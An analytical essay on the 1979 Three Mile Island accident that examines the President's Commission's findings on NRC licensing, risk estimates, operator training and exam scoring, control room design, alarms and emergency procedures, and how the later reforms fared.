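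He has a point about the hydrogen, but his other objection helps the industry less than he seems to have thought. If engineers had already predicted this kind of accident, the licensing review could have used their work but did not.

### The chance of an accident in 400 reactor-years

The Commission went further in its finding A.16, arguing that an accident like the one at Three Mile Island "should have been expected". It relied on the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated how often reactor accidents would happen. The team drew event trees, which start with a fault and branch each time a piece of equipment works or fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the chance of that accident.

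The Commission's claim can be checked with a short calculation. Suppose a certain kind of accident happens at an average rate of *f* per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and one accident does not make another more or less likely. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by 1979, so the expected number of accidents is 400*f*, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−400*f*).

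The technical staff gave the results without stating *f*. The study's best estimates implied a 13 per cent chance of an accident by the time of Three Mile Island, and its upper bounds implied an 80 per cent chance. If both results refer to 400 reactor-years, the formula can be solved for *f*. For the best estimate, 400*f* = −ln(1 − 0.13), or about 0.14, so *f* is about 0.00035. For the upper bound, *f* is about 0.004. For comparison, the table also includes the study's best-known figure of one core melt in roughly 20,000 reactor-years.

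| Event and estimate | *f* per reactor-year | Expected number in 400 reactor-years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core melt, best estimate | 0.00005 | 0.02 | 2% |
| The staff's "accident", best estimate | 0.00035 | 0.14 | 13% |
| The staff's "accident", upper bound | 0.004 | 1.6 | 80% |

It matters which event *f* measures, but the staff called it only "an accident". *f* probably measures accidents like Three Mile Island as people understood it in 1979, in which a small leak or an ordinary fault escalates and damages the reactor without melting the core. The staff can't have meant a core melt, which would have given 2 per cent. They probably didn't mean just a relief valve sticking open, either, because that had happened at least three times in about 400 reactor-years (at Davis-Besse in 1977 and at Unit 2 in 1978 and 1979), a rate nearly twice the upper bound.

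That understanding turned out to be wrong, since about half of the core had melted. Depending on how much melting would count as a core melt in the study, the accident may belong closer to the 2 per cent row than the Commission realized.

The Commission said that the accident should have been expected. If "expected" means more likely than not, 400*f* must be greater than ln 2, so *f* must be above about 0.0017. The best estimate is only a fifth of that, which makes the odds nearly seven to one against an accident. The Commission's claim is justified only if *f* is close to the upper bound. The staff were more careful in one place, where they wrote that the accident was "within the bounds" of the study's predictions.

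If "expected" means that the NRC should have planned for such an accident, the Commission was clearly right. Even the best estimate implies one about every 40 years with 72 reactors running, and one about every 17 or 18 years if the 92 with construction permits are included. A regulator can't reasonably leave crews unprepared for something likely to happen during their careers.

A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and thought the study greatly understated their uncertainty. The NRC accepted this and stopped treating the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. So the Commission was criticizing the NRC for not acting on figures that the NRC had good reason to distrust.

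But the study also ranked accidents by risk, and according to the staff nobody contested the ranking. Most of the risk came from small breaks and from accidents that began with ordinary operating faults, and much less of it from the large pipe break that the NRC had studied closely. The study discussed a relief valve failing to close, used operating experience to estimate how often this would happen, and noted that operators would have to act to prevent a meltdown. The ranking was enough to show that the NRC was putting most of its effort into the wrong accident, whether or not the 13 per cent was right.

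The study team had already found a weak point in the safety systems of the reactor at Surry, in Virginia, and the plant had changed its inspection procedures. By the study's estimate, this made one of the accidents that contributed most to the risk 20 times less likely. The NRC could have looked for weak points at other plants, but Budnitz testified that the agency had taken the study as an affirmation of its good work.

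### The two-mile zone

The two-mile planning zone that Kemeny mentioned to Congress came from another calculation that met the requirements but left the practical question unanswered. NRC rules required a "low population zone" around each plant. To draw it, the applicant assumed a severe release of radioactive material from the fuel into the containment and calculated how much would leak into the air. The edge of the zone was where a person who stayed there while the whole cloud passed would receive no more than 25,000 millirem.

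During the accident, officials considered a 20-mile evacuation, which would have covered 100 times the area of the 2-mile low population zone used in licensing. Yet even a person at the site boundary would have received less than 1/250 of the radiation dose used to set that zone's boundary.

The zone may have been adequate and the officials may have panicked. Pigford blamed NRC officials who had misinterpreted the release of 30 March and misjudged the hydrogen bubble. He was right about their errors, and the radiation that escaped did not warrant a 20-mile evacuation.

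The two-mile zone was based on a dose limit of 25,000 millirem, which a person would take at least 200 years to receive from natural background radiation near the plant. Few officials would tell a family two and a half miles away to stay at home because their dose would be slightly below that limit. The calculation also assumed that the containment would hold and leak only slowly, but the officials were afraid of an explosion that might break it open. They therefore could not use the two-mile zone to judge how far away people would be safe.

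Pigford noted that the Commission had considered the zone only for what it implied about the doses at which to evacuate. Some commissioners wanted to reverse approvals for existing sites in favour of more remote ones, and he was right that this evidence did not support doing so. The zone shows a gap in emergency planning but does not establish whether the plants were in the wrong places.

### Inspections, exemptions and unanswered questions

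Inspections of a running plant might have caught what the licensing review had missed, but the principal inspector for Unit 2 completed one shortly before the accident without physically examining any equipment. The Commission reported that this inspector had read the utility's records and interviewed its staff. In 1978, GAO had found a similar pattern at construction sites, where inspectors did little testing of their own and relied heavily on the utilities' self-evaluations. In a survey the NRC commissioned that year, most inspectors said their procedures were unclear and gave too little technical guidance.

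Pigford thought it would be impractical for the NRC to test much of the construction work itself because of the enormous resources needed. He preferred careful audits of the industry's own tests, and pointed out that the agency already had full-time inspectors at some plants. This is a fair answer to the demand for independent testing, but it does not explain an inspection in which nobody looked at a valve or a pump, although doing so would have taken few resources. Records can show that a utility has done its paperwork, and often that it has done the work, but an inspector has to check some equipment to know how far to trust the records.

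A plant could also comply with the rules because the NRC had exempted it from some of them. The Commission's inquiry counted 92 exemption requests that the NRC had granted and ten that it had refused, an approval rate of about 90 per cent. The rate alone is weak evidence of leniency without knowing what each exemption allowed. Utilities may have asked only when they expected to succeed, and some exemptions may have concerned deadlines or technicalities. But the exemptions meant that two plants could both be in full compliance while meeting different requirements.

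A plant's age also affected what the NRC checked. In 1975 the agency adopted a Standard Review Plan, which set out what its staff should check in an application. It decided not to apply the plan to plants that had received construction permits before 1 September of that year, and Unit 2's permit dated from 1969. One item in the plan required that more than one kind of signal be able to seal off the containment automatically in an accident. Unit 2's containment sealed automatically only when the pressure inside rose more than 4 pounds per square inch, which took several hours on 28 March. Roger Mattson, who directed the NRC's Division of Systems Safety, said the agency would probably have applied this item to plants like Unit 2 if it had gone through the plan requirement by requirement.

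The delay had little effect on the small releases of radioactivity, so this gap in the review did little harm. Pigford thought the Commission had given the NRC too little credit for a programme of reviewing older plants, which had been running for more than three years and had led to physical changes at some of them. The programme had evidently not dealt with the containment at Unit 2.

The NRC could also postpone a safety question by calling it "generic", meaning that it applied to several plants. A plant could then get its licence before anyone had answered the question. Some generic problems stayed open for years, including what would happen if a reactor's control rods failed to shut it down when needed. In 1976, while the NRC was reviewing Unit 2 for its operating licence, the standing committee of outside experts recommended further study of various possible accidents, including unlikely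 ones, before the plant began commercial operation. The NRC staff classified this as a generic issue, and two years later the agency licensed Unit 2 without resolving it.

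## Operators who met the training standard and were not prepared

The safety analyses assumed a competent crew, but the NRC did check the operators. To get a licence, each had to pass a written examination and an operating test, in which an examiner asked questions and had the candidate use or explain the equipment. In finding F of its report, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island examined why operators who had scored above the national average were so badly prepared. The plant's training programme met the NRC's standard, but the Commission found that the programme was inadequate and had made the accident significantly worse.

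Operator training is the Commission's clearest evidence that complying with regulations was not enough to ensure safety. The utility had broken other rules at the plant, but in finding F the Commission did not accuse it of breaking any on operator training.

Most of the other investigators whose work GAO reviewed in *Three Mile Island* also listed the operators' training among the causes of the accident.

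### What the marks measured

The training standard set requirements for the programme, such as the subjects of the course and the experience a candidate needed. An examination mark shows what a candidate knew that day about the subjects the examiner chose. Neither directly measures whether an operator can handle an unforeseen event, which requires noticing that the plant is not behaving as expected and working out why, quickly and with alarms going off.

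Marks can still be good evidence of this ability if the questions require it. Asking which pumps start when the pressure drops mostly tests memory, but an examiner can test whether the candidate understands the plant by describing a falling pressure and a rising water level and asking where the water is going.

Although no training programme can rehearse every accident or be fairly condemned for one crew's failure, the idea this crew needed was not advanced. Water at 600°F boils once the pressure falls below about 1,540 pounds per square inch, and the control room had gauges for both temperature and pressure. Within the first ten minutes, anyone who checked the two readings against a standard table could have seen that the water was starting to boil. The level in the pressurizer then no longer indicated how much water was left.

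The comparison with the national average offers limited reassurance, because it only ranks the plant's candidates against others who took the same kind of examination. If the questions didn't test the ability to diagnose an accident, a candidate could score well above average without having it. The comparison does make it harder to blame the accident on a few unusually weak students, as does the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, where the crew also cut back the emergency water when they saw the level rising.

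There is some evidence that poor training was common. A panel from Pacific Northwest Laboratory, a government research centre, estimated for the NRC how much utilities would gain from better training. It put only 15 per cent of reactor licensees in the group that already had a good programme and good operators. The figure was an expert guess, not a survey result, but it supports extending finding F beyond one utility, which the Commission could not do on its own evidence.

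### A pass on average

The NRC's Operator Licensing Branch wrote and gave the initial examinations and did little else. Its staff occasionally visited reactor suppliers for informal spot checks. In 1976 they reviewed Babcock & Wilcox's course for new operators on paper and made no comment. The NRC did not regularly review training programmes in depth and had no criteria for who could teach in them.

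The Commission also found no minimum educational requirement for people seeking an operator's licence, and no requirement to check their psychological fitness or criminal records.

The most obvious flaw was how the NRC combined marks. In 1979 a candidate needed an average of 70 per cent on the written examination, with no minimum for any one section. The Commission complained that a candidate could therefore fail the sections on emergency procedures and equipment and still qualify to operate a reactor. The requalification examinations that utilities gave to licensed operators had the same flaw.

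The operator's exam paper had seven sections, including one on safety and emergency systems and another on procedures, both normal and emergency. Assume, for simplicity, that all seven carried equal weight and that a candidate needed 70 per cent overall to pass. Someone who averaged 82 per cent on the other five sections could pass with an average of 40 per cent on these two, and someone who averaged 98 per cent could leave both blank.

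In March 1980, a year after the accident, the NRC raised the pass mark to 80 per cent overall and added a minimum of 70 per cent in each section. The table applies both rules to four imaginary candidates, again with seven equal sections.

| Candidate | Five other sections | Two emergency sections | Overall | 1979 rule | 1980 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 40% | 70% | Pass | Fail |
| B | 96% | 40% | 80% | Pass | Fail |
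| C | 69% | 69% | 69% | Fail | Fail |
| D | 84% | 70% | 80% | Pass | Pass |

Under the 1979 rule, candidate A gets a licence and candidate C does not, although C knows far more about emergencies. Candidate B would pass even with the higher overall pass mark, so the NRC also needed the minimum mark for each section.

That minimum works only if the sections are fairly narrow. For much of the 1980s the NRC used four broader sections. One combined normal, abnormal and emergency procedures with radiation control. If emergencies carried half the marks in that section, a candidate with full marks on the other half could get 40 per cent on emergencies and still score 70 per cent for the section.

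In finding F, the Commission described what the old rule allowed but did not say how many operators had qualified this way. Operators at Three Mile Island had above-average marks, but some of them may still have qualified this way, because a good total can include a low score in one section.

### Training split between two companies

Metropolitan Edison was legally responsible for training its operators, but it paid Babcock & Wilcox to do part of the work. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island called operator training "the clearest example" of what goes wrong when companies divide responsibility.

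The utility's part of the programme had too few staff and paid little attention to how a reactor works or to the biological hazards of radiation. Instructors decided the content themselves and had no more formal education than their students. The station manager, the unit superintendent and the supervisor of operations took no part in the training. Auxiliary operators, who worked outside the control room and could affect the reactor's power or handle radioactive material, had no formally defined training programme.

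Many reactor operators at the time came from the nuclear navy, and Metropolitan Edison seems to have relied on that experience without checking it. The Commission found that the company had not asked former navy reactor staff for permission to see their service records.

Babcock & Wilcox did only what its contract required. Its training department created the courses on its own, without a formal syllabus or training manuals, and had little contact with the engineers who designed the plants. As a result, the people who best understood how the reactor would behave in an accident did not teach the operators about it.

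The company also provided the simulator, a copy of a control room in which a computer simulated the reactor. The exercises did not prepare operators for accidents with several failures. Before 28 March 1979 the simulator could not show the water level in the pressurizer rising while the pressure in the system fell.

This was a serious limitation because level and pressure move together in most of the situations operators practised. Extra water squeezes the steam cushion and raises both, while a leak from a main pipe lowers both. A leak at the top of the pressurizer is the exception. An operator could spend many hours on the simulator and always find that a high level meant plenty of water. Besides leaving a gap in the crew's knowledge, the training had probably made them more confident in a rule that was wrong that morning. More practice on the same simulator would have increased that confidence.

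Operators had learned to rule out some accidents. In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a former operator recalls that it was "pretty much embedded in your head" that a core meltdown was impossible. One person's memory, decades later, is weak evidence about a whole profession, but it fits with how slow the crew was to suspect that the core was being damaged.

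Finding F supports the displacement claim less strongly than the insufficiency claim. A supplier that does only what its contract requires has something like the attitude the Commission complained about, but a contract is not a regulation, and a staff shortage would also explain a poor course. Without the NRC's standard, the utility might have trained its operators even less. The better evidence for displacement concerns the NRC itself, whose examiners saw candidates from plants across the country. Nothing in finding F suggests that anyone at the agency had checked whether operators with high marks did better in emergencies.

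### What became of the recommendations

The NRC started work on the problem before the Commission reported. According to an NRC staff paper, the agency's leaders asked on 30 April 1979 for a thorough review of operator qualifications, especially training for accidents. Two weeks later GAO sent Senator Richard Schweiker of Pennsylvania a report on the licensing programme that raised several questions but recommended no changes.

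In *NRC's Operator Licensing Program*, GAO distinguished errors by licensed operators from errors by managers, maintenance workers and technical staff, who did not need a licence. Better examinations for operators would do nothing about errors by unlicensed staff. At Three Mile Island, the NRC had agreed that the station manager and the unit superintendent need only be qualified to sit the senior operator's examination, without holding the licence.

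The Commission wanted to rebuild the whole training system. In recommendations A.4.a and C.1, it proposed that every operator graduate from a training institution accredited by the regulator. Qualified instructors there would teach reactor fundamentals, radiation hazards and emergency response. Under C.2, utilities would then train the graduates for a particular plant, and the regulator would examine them for their first licence and when they renewed it. Candidates would have to pass every part. C.3 called for training throughout an operator's career and for making licences depend on simulator performance, and C.4 called for research to make simulators more realistic.

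The NRC acted fastest on the examination. As well as setting new pass marks, it added questions in 1980 on thermodynamics, heat transfer and fluid flow, which cover the boiling that the crew had failed to recognize. It later introduced a separate test of fundamentals that candidates took before the examination for their own plant.

The NRC's own review of the accident also led to a requirement that, from 1980, every plant have a shift technical advisor, someone with engineering training who could help the crew understand an abnormal event. This put some of the missing knowledge in or near the control room without waiting for utilities to retrain their operators. In 1985 the NRC let utilities combine the job with that of a senior operator. The combined role saves a salary and gives the knowledge to someone with authority, but the crew loses an adviser who can stand back from the controls.

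Requiring simulators took longer. In 1987 the NRC revised Part 55, the section of its regulations on operators' licences, and from May 1991 it required operating tests to be held on a simulator that matched the plant or on an alternative it had approved. Licensed operators also had to keep training in cycles of no more than two years, with a comprehensive written examination each cycle and an operating test every year. These requirements are quite close to what the Commission had recommended in C.3.

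The 1987 rule also required operators to pass an examination given by the NRC before renewing their six-year licences, as the Commission had recommended in C.2. The NRC dropped this requirement in 1994. Since then the utilities have given the requalification examinations, and NRC inspectors have checked how they do it. This uses the agency's examiners more efficiently, but an operator may now take an NRC examination only once in a career.

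The regulator never accredited the training institutions. Instead, the industry's own Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) began accrediting the programmes that utilities ran at their plants to train their operators. In 1985 it formed the National Academy for Nuclear Training to bring this work together. A board that includes members from outside the industry decides whether to grant or renew accreditation.

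The NRC's reliance on INPO led to a dispute over whether training needed a binding rule. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress had told the agency to issue regulations or other guidance on training. The NRC responded in 1985 with a policy statement endorsing INPO's accreditation. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court held that Congress had meant the regulations or guidance to be binding.

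The NRC published the resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.120, on 26 April 1993, more than thirteen years after the Commission's report. The rule covers supervisors, technicians, maintenance workers and other staff whom the operator examinations do not cover, which addresses GAO's 1979 point. A utility must analyze each job, derive learning objectives from that analysis, train and test people against them, and revise the training based on how they perform at work.

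That last step matters most here because it checks the course against performance on the job. On paper, at least, a utility can no longer meet the training standard just by running the course and recording good marks. But it can base revisions only on events that have already happened, and serious accidents are very rare.

The Commission had also criticized the lack of a minimum education requirement. The NRC considered requiring senior operators to have a university degree but decided against it in 1989 and instead encouraged utilities to offer more education. Many operators had opposed the degree requirement because it would have blocked promotion for experienced people without degrees. Their objection was reasonable, since a degree is another credential that may not help an operator diagnose a leak.

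### The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island

The utility had trouble with its first attempt at better training. In 1979 the NRC ordered Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, to stay shut until hearings had examined the company's management and other issues. Operators there took the tougher examination in April 1981, and two senior operators cheated on it. In May 1984 an NRC appeal board ordered further hearings on whether operator training was adequate, according to the utility's *Licensee's Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*.

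The utility's witnesses, Leonard, Newton and Ross, described a major effort since the accident to train and retrain Unit 1's operators through classroom teaching, work at the plant and continuous testing. The licensing board eventually accepted the programme, and the reactor restarted in October 1985.

The NRC and the utility had both made more testing a large part of the remedy, but a stricter examination gives weak candidates more reason to cheat. The hearings at least made the utility explain its training to outsiders, which nobody had required before Unit 2 started up.

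### The rules in 2026

The NRC is now revising much of this system. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (NRC, February 2026) lists two new sets of rules for future reactors and a revision of Part 55. The Part 55 revision belongs to a package that would amend eight parts of the regulations, according to the Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules* (2026).

The NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules in September. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists "flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" among the changes, which would apply to existing and new plants. Flexibility could mean simpler paperwork or less testing. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the package would keep strong safety margins while removing unnecessary constraints.

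The NRC unveiled Part 53, its final rule for new designs, on 25 March 2026. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) describes it as the first new framework for licensing reactors since 1989, open to any type of reactor. In its 2024 draft of the rule, the NRC had proposed that some plants able to withstand an accident without human help could use operators with a general licence, whom it would not examine individually. That is sensible if operators can do nothing to make an accident worse, but at Unit 2 the automatic systems would also have handled the accident if the crew had left them alone.

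The NRC has already changed the examination. In recent versions of its standards, a reactor operator answers 75 written questions and needs 80 per cent overall, with no minimum for each subject. Senior operators answer 25 more and must get at least 70 per cent on those 25. A reactor operator can therefore pass with 15 wrong answers. If 27 of the 75 questions concern emergencies and abnormal events, which is about the usual share, a candidate could get 15 of those wrong and still pass, with 12 right out of 27, or 44 per cent.

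The NRC has also dropped the separate test of fundamentals and moved those questions into the written examination for each plant. A candidate could get all of them wrong and still pass, unless the examination has more than 15. Few people who know that little about reactors would get nearly everything else right, and utilities test fundamentals during their own training. But the change brings back some of the averaging the Commission objected to in finding F.

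The operating test partly makes up for this weakness. Candidates have to pass it separately, so good written answers cannot offset a bad performance in the simulator. The NRC also now grades errors in this test by how much they matter for safety. This addresses the problem better than a minimum score for each section would, because an error that could uncover the core should count for more than a slip in routine work.

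The rules for simulators are also changing. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Guide for Nuclear Plant Operator Training Simulators* summarizes a draft guide in which the NRC endorses a 2018 industry standard. Simulators for operating tests and requalification must have enough scope and fidelity for those purposes. The 1979 simulator lacked fidelity because it could not reproduce a combination of readings that a real plant could produce. Engineers can check a simulator against calculations and records of past events, but it is harder to know whether it would behave correctly in an accident nobody has thought to calculate.

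The NRC estimates that 94 respondents spend 171,299 hours a year on the reporting and record-keeping that Part 55 requires for operator licensing, or about 1,800 hours each. That is less than one full-time job, so these particular forms seem unlikely to distract a plant from safety.

### Whether operators got better

The changes seem to have helped, but nobody has cleanly measured by how much. The NRC predicted that reviews of training and qualifications would significantly reduce overall human error, mainly because so many utilities had plenty of room to improve. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training* describes the path to the 1993 rule as bumpy and slow but concludes that it made plants safer. The organization often criticizes the NRC, so its favourable verdict carries some weight.

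American reactors did become more reliable. In the early 1980s a typical reactor shut down automatically several times a year, and by the late 1990s this happened less than once a year. Better training probably contributed, but utilities also improved their equipment, maintenance and procedures in those years, and had strong financial reasons to keep their plants running. These causes cannot be separated using the trend alone, which mostly reflects ordinary faults.

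A more direct test would compare operators' examination marks with how they later handled real events. The NRC's record-keeping rules will make this difficult. PolicyRisk's *NRC Updates Records for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Licenses* (2026) reports that the agency schedules records of examination packages to be destroyed four years after the next examination, and operator licensing files when they are ten years old.

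Two later accidents give some idea of what crews had learned. In January 1982 a tube broke in a steam generator at the Ginna plant in New York State. The operators opened the relief valve to lower the pressure, it stuck open, and they closed the block valve behind it. In June 1985 Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater, and a relief valve stuck open. That crew also closed the block valve, but one operator had earlier pressed the wrong buttons and cut off the backup feedwater.

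Both crews did what nobody at Unit 2 had done for more than two hours. But by then every operator in the country had heard about the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, and plants had better ways of showing whether a relief valve was open. The two cases are good evidence that crews had learned to handle that accident, but much weaker evidence that they could diagnose an unfamiliar one. The Ginna operators also ran the emergency pumps longer than necessary, apparently because they were wary of shutting them off too soon. The extra water helped force open a safety valve on the damaged steam generator, which released a small amount of radioactive steam.

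## Control rooms, alarms and written procedures

In its *Report Of The President's Commission*, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island listed four influences on the crew's mistakes: poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. The Commission traced these faults to the utility, its suppliers and the NRC, and thought they made an accident like this one "eventually inevitable".

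Control rooms and procedures fall under human factors, the study and design of equipment, displays and procedures to suit the people who use them. The field developed from work on military aircraft in the Second World War, when psychologists found that pilots were crashing partly because designers had put look-alike controls side by side. By 1979 the field was well established, but the NRC hardly considered it in its licence reviews.

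### Why the safety analysis left out the operator

Roger Mattson, the NRC's director of systems safety, explained why at a public hearing of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The Commission counted him using the word "mindset" five times in ten minutes. He said people at the agency had thought "that the operator was a force for good", so they considered it conservative to leave him out.

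An engineer's calculation is conservative if its errors overstate the danger. Leaving out a spare pump is conservative because the real plant, which has the pump, is safer than calculated. Reviewers treated operators similarly. They generally did not let an applicant count on any help from the crew in the first ten minutes or so of an accident, so the automatic systems had to be sufficient on their own. At Unit 2, the crew cut back the emergency water within five minutes, when a typical analysis would have assumed they were doing nothing.

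Suppose automatic cooling fails in a fraction *f* of accidents, operators restore cooling in a fraction *r* of those cases, and they mistakenly turn off working cooling in a fraction *h* of the other accidents. The chance of losing cooling is then *f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)*h*. An analysis that leaves out operators gives *f*, which is conservative only if *fr* is greater than (1 − *f*)*h*.

If cooling fails once in 1,000 accidents and the operators restore it in half of those cases, an analysis that leaves operators out understates the danger once they turn off working cooling more than about once in 2,000 accidents. If they do it once in 100, the true chance of losing cooling is about one in 95, more than ten times the calculated figure. The one-in-2,000 limit gets lower as equipment improves, because operators have fewer failures to correct and just as many chances to interfere, so the industry's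 long effort to make its equipment reliable had made it less safe to leave operators out of the analysis.

Mattson also testified that no office at the NRC examined the interface between people and machines. No one at the agency was therefore responsible for objecting to an applicant's poor control room design.

### The control room at Unit 2

The light for the relief valve showed the command sent to the valve, but the crew read it as the valve's position. They could have checked it against other instruments, but each of those had its own problem.

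One sign that the valve was open was the temperature of the pipe behind it. The shift supervisor remembered readings of around 230°F, though the records show they reached 285°F. Steam cools as it expands through a valve, so even a wide-open valve will not heat the pipe to near the 600°F of the reactor's water. The readings looked as though the leak the crew already knew about had become somewhat worse.

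The drain tank that collected the steam was a better clue. Its gauges were on the back of the control panel, where nobody at the main controls could see them. The pressure in the tank rose until a disc designed to burst gave way, about 15 minutes into the accident. The pressure then dropped, so anyone who checked the pressure gauge later would have missed the clearest sign of a leak.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the accident, and nothing ranked them or silenced the trivial ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, testified: "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The Commission's staff found that at least 52 alarms were lit even when the plant was running normally. Operators who see dozens of lit alarms every day reasonably learn that a lit alarm usually needs no action. During the accident, they had to pick out the few that mattered from a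 panel that was already partly lit.

A computer printer listed the alarms in order, which might have helped the crew reconstruct what had happened. But it fell more than two hours behind, so near the end of the leak the crew could still have been reading alarms from the beginning. The printer also jammed at one point.

Core temperature readings were no more helpful. The computer printed question marks for anything above 700°F. Technicians later measured some of the sensors by hand and got figures above 2,000°F, but plant staff doubted them because other readings were far lower.

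These defects made the accident harder to recognize but not impossible. At Davis-Besse in 1977, the crew took about twenty minutes to work out that their relief valve was open. At Unit 2, the NRC's inquiry gave much of the credit for closing the block valve to a supervisor who had just arrived and had the same gauges as the crew. It is hard to say how much of the blame belongs to training and how much to the displays, because a better-trained crew might have recognized the problem despite the poor displays, and better displays would have demanded less of the crew.

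None of these features broke a specific requirement. The regulations included a general criterion that operators must be able to keep the reactor safe from the control room, even after a loss of cooling water. In practice, an applicant could meet it by showing that the room had the necessary controls and would protect the crew from radiation. Unit 2's room might have failed the criterion on a strict reading, but the NRC had no standard for how many alarms were too many or where the gauges should go. The relief valve's light had not been closely reviewed because the valve was not classified as "safety-related".

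While designing much of the plant, the engineering firm Burns and Roe recognized that too many alarms could be dangerous. It never solved the problem or systematically studied how the control room would work in a serious accident, and the NRC did not require it to do either.

### Emergency procedures

The plant's emergency procedures were arranged by type of accident. Each listed the symptoms, then the automatic responses to expect, then the steps for the operators to take. The operators had to decide which accident they were having before they could use the right procedure.

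The procedure for a loss of cooling water listed falling pressure and a falling water level in the pressurizer among its symptoms. At Unit 2 the pressure fell but the level rose. An operator who compared the gauges with the list could have concluded that this was not a loss of cooling water. The procedures were also written for one accident at a time, and the crew had lost their feedwater as well.

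One procedure gave a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign that the relief valve was open, and the temperature that morning was well above that. But this information helped only a crew that already suspected the valve. Human factors specialists who examined the procedures after the accident considered them primitive compared with those in other industries.

The NRC required written procedures for many emergencies, and Unit 2 had them. It did not require the utility to test whether a crew could find the right procedure during a simulated accident without being told what the accident was. Such a test would have been fairly inexpensive, although the simulator of the time could not have produced the readings of 28 March.

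### Warnings before the accident

Stephen Hanauer, a senior technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission and then at the NRC, warned in 1973 and again in 1975 that human performance was being neglected. In the 1975 memorandum, he wrote that reactor designs did not adequately allow for people's limitations. He wanted the agency to find ways to improve operators' performance and to make equipment less dependent on it.

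The Reactor Safety Study, published the same year, included human error in its estimates. Its specialists also noticed that the controls and displays at the plants they studied departed from standards routine for military equipment.

In 1977 the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, published a review of five control rooms by a team from the aerospace company Lockheed. The team found gauges that operators could not easily read from where they worked, long rows of identical switches, and related controls and displays placed far apart. Joseph Seminara, a member of the team, photographed a control panel where the operators had fitted beer-tap handles over two similar levers to tell them apart.

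Unit 2 was still under construction at the time, and the faults at these five plants make it unlikely that its control room was an exception. These faults support a judgment about the whole industry more strongly than most of the Commission's evidence did.

The most specific warning came from Edward Frederick, a Unit 2 operator who would be at the controls on the morning of the accident. After an incident in April 1978, he complained to his managers that the alarm system was too badly designed to be much help in an emergency. He offered to discuss improvements, but the utility did not correct the problem.

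Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for the state of the control room. Most of the warnings were broad, however, and Hanauer's memorandum did not specify what to fix. A human factors review at each plant could have produced a list of repairs, but the NRC had no office to conduct such reviews.

### The recommendations and what replaced the old control rooms

In recommendation A.4.c, the Commission wanted the NRC to review and approve control room designs, and to consider whether operators needed more instruments. In recommendation D.1, it asked for a review of equipment from the operator's point of view. Its examples included showing the actual positions of valves, measuring the full range of temperatures in the reactor vessel, and using computers to display the most important readings clearly. Some commissioners wanted complete modernization, but all agreed that a few fairly inexpensive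 changes would have made the accident much easier to manage.

In recommendation B.5, the Commission called for procedures that were clear, concise and based on both engineering knowledge and the practical work of running a plant. For emergencies, it wanted "clear diagnostic instructions" to help operators identify what had gone wrong.

The NRC first told utilities, in 1979, to install a reliable indication of whether relief and safety valves were open, using either a position sensor or a way of detecting flow in the pipe behind the valve. Many plants used acoustic sensors that pick up the noise of escaping steam. The NRC also required a meter showing how far the water in the primary system was from boiling, so that operators no longer had to work it out from two gauges and a table.

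By 1981 the NRC had a Division of Human Factors Safety, with Hanauer as its first director. That year the division published *Guidelines for Control Room Design Reviews* (NUREG-0700). A utility had to plan its review, examine the control room, record each "human engineering discrepancy" and assess which ones needed correcting. Many could be corrected with new labels or painted lines around related controls, while others required moving or replacing instruments.

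Some utilities had started earlier. GPU Service Corporation's *A Review of the Three Mile Island Unit 1 Control Room* (1980) recommended improvements at the undamaged reactor after a detailed engineering study. Opponents of restarting the reactor had challenged the control room's design in the hearings, and the company's witnesses on the subject included Thomas Sheridan, a human factors specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The hearings let the public question control room design, which the NRC had barely reviewed before the accident.

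The NRC also required a safety parameter display, usually a computer screen, to bring together the most important readings. It had to cover control of the chain reaction, core cooling, the condition of the primary system, radioactivity and the state of the containment. The NRC did not require the display to meet the standards for safety-related equipment, so operators had to be able to manage an emergency without it.

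The new procedures differed somewhat from what the Commission had recommended. B.5 would have helped operators diagnose the accident, but the symptom-based procedures of the 1980s let them protect the core before they knew what was wrong. For a reactor like Unit 2, the first steps run roughly as follows:

1. Confirm that the chain reaction has stopped.
2. Compare the water's temperature and pressure to see whether it is safely below boiling.
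3. If it is not, run high-pressure injection at full flow and leave it on until it is.
4. Check whether the steam generators are removing the right amount of heat, and look for leaks.

On 28 March, a crew following these steps would have left the emergency pumps running even if nobody had realized the relief valve was open. The steps are a better remedy than a longer list of accidents because they also cover some accidents nobody has listed. They still depend on the engineers having chosen the right symptoms and on the instruments working.

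### Evidence that the changes helped

The loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse in June 1985 was an early test of the new equipment. The NRC's investigators found that both channels of the safety parameter display were already out of order. The plant had an acoustic monitor on the relief valve, but the operator did not look at it when the valve stuck open. He judged from a steady water level in the pressurizer that the valve was closed, a mistake similar to the one made at Unit 2. When the pressure kept falling, he shut the block valve as a precaution.

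So that crew's success owed more to caution, which makes it weaker evidence for better valve indicators than it appears. The operator who pressed the wrong buttons and cut off the backup feedwater was working at a poorly laid-out and poorly labelled panel. Six years after Three Mile Island, a utility could own the required display without having it available in an emergency.

In 1989 the NRC asked utilities to certify that their safety parameter displays met its requirements, because its staff had found many that did not. In the late 1980s its inspectors also found emergency procedures with instructions that were hard to use, often because a utility had not followed its own guide to writing them. Utilities had produced the required documents, but some had done little to check whether operators could use them.

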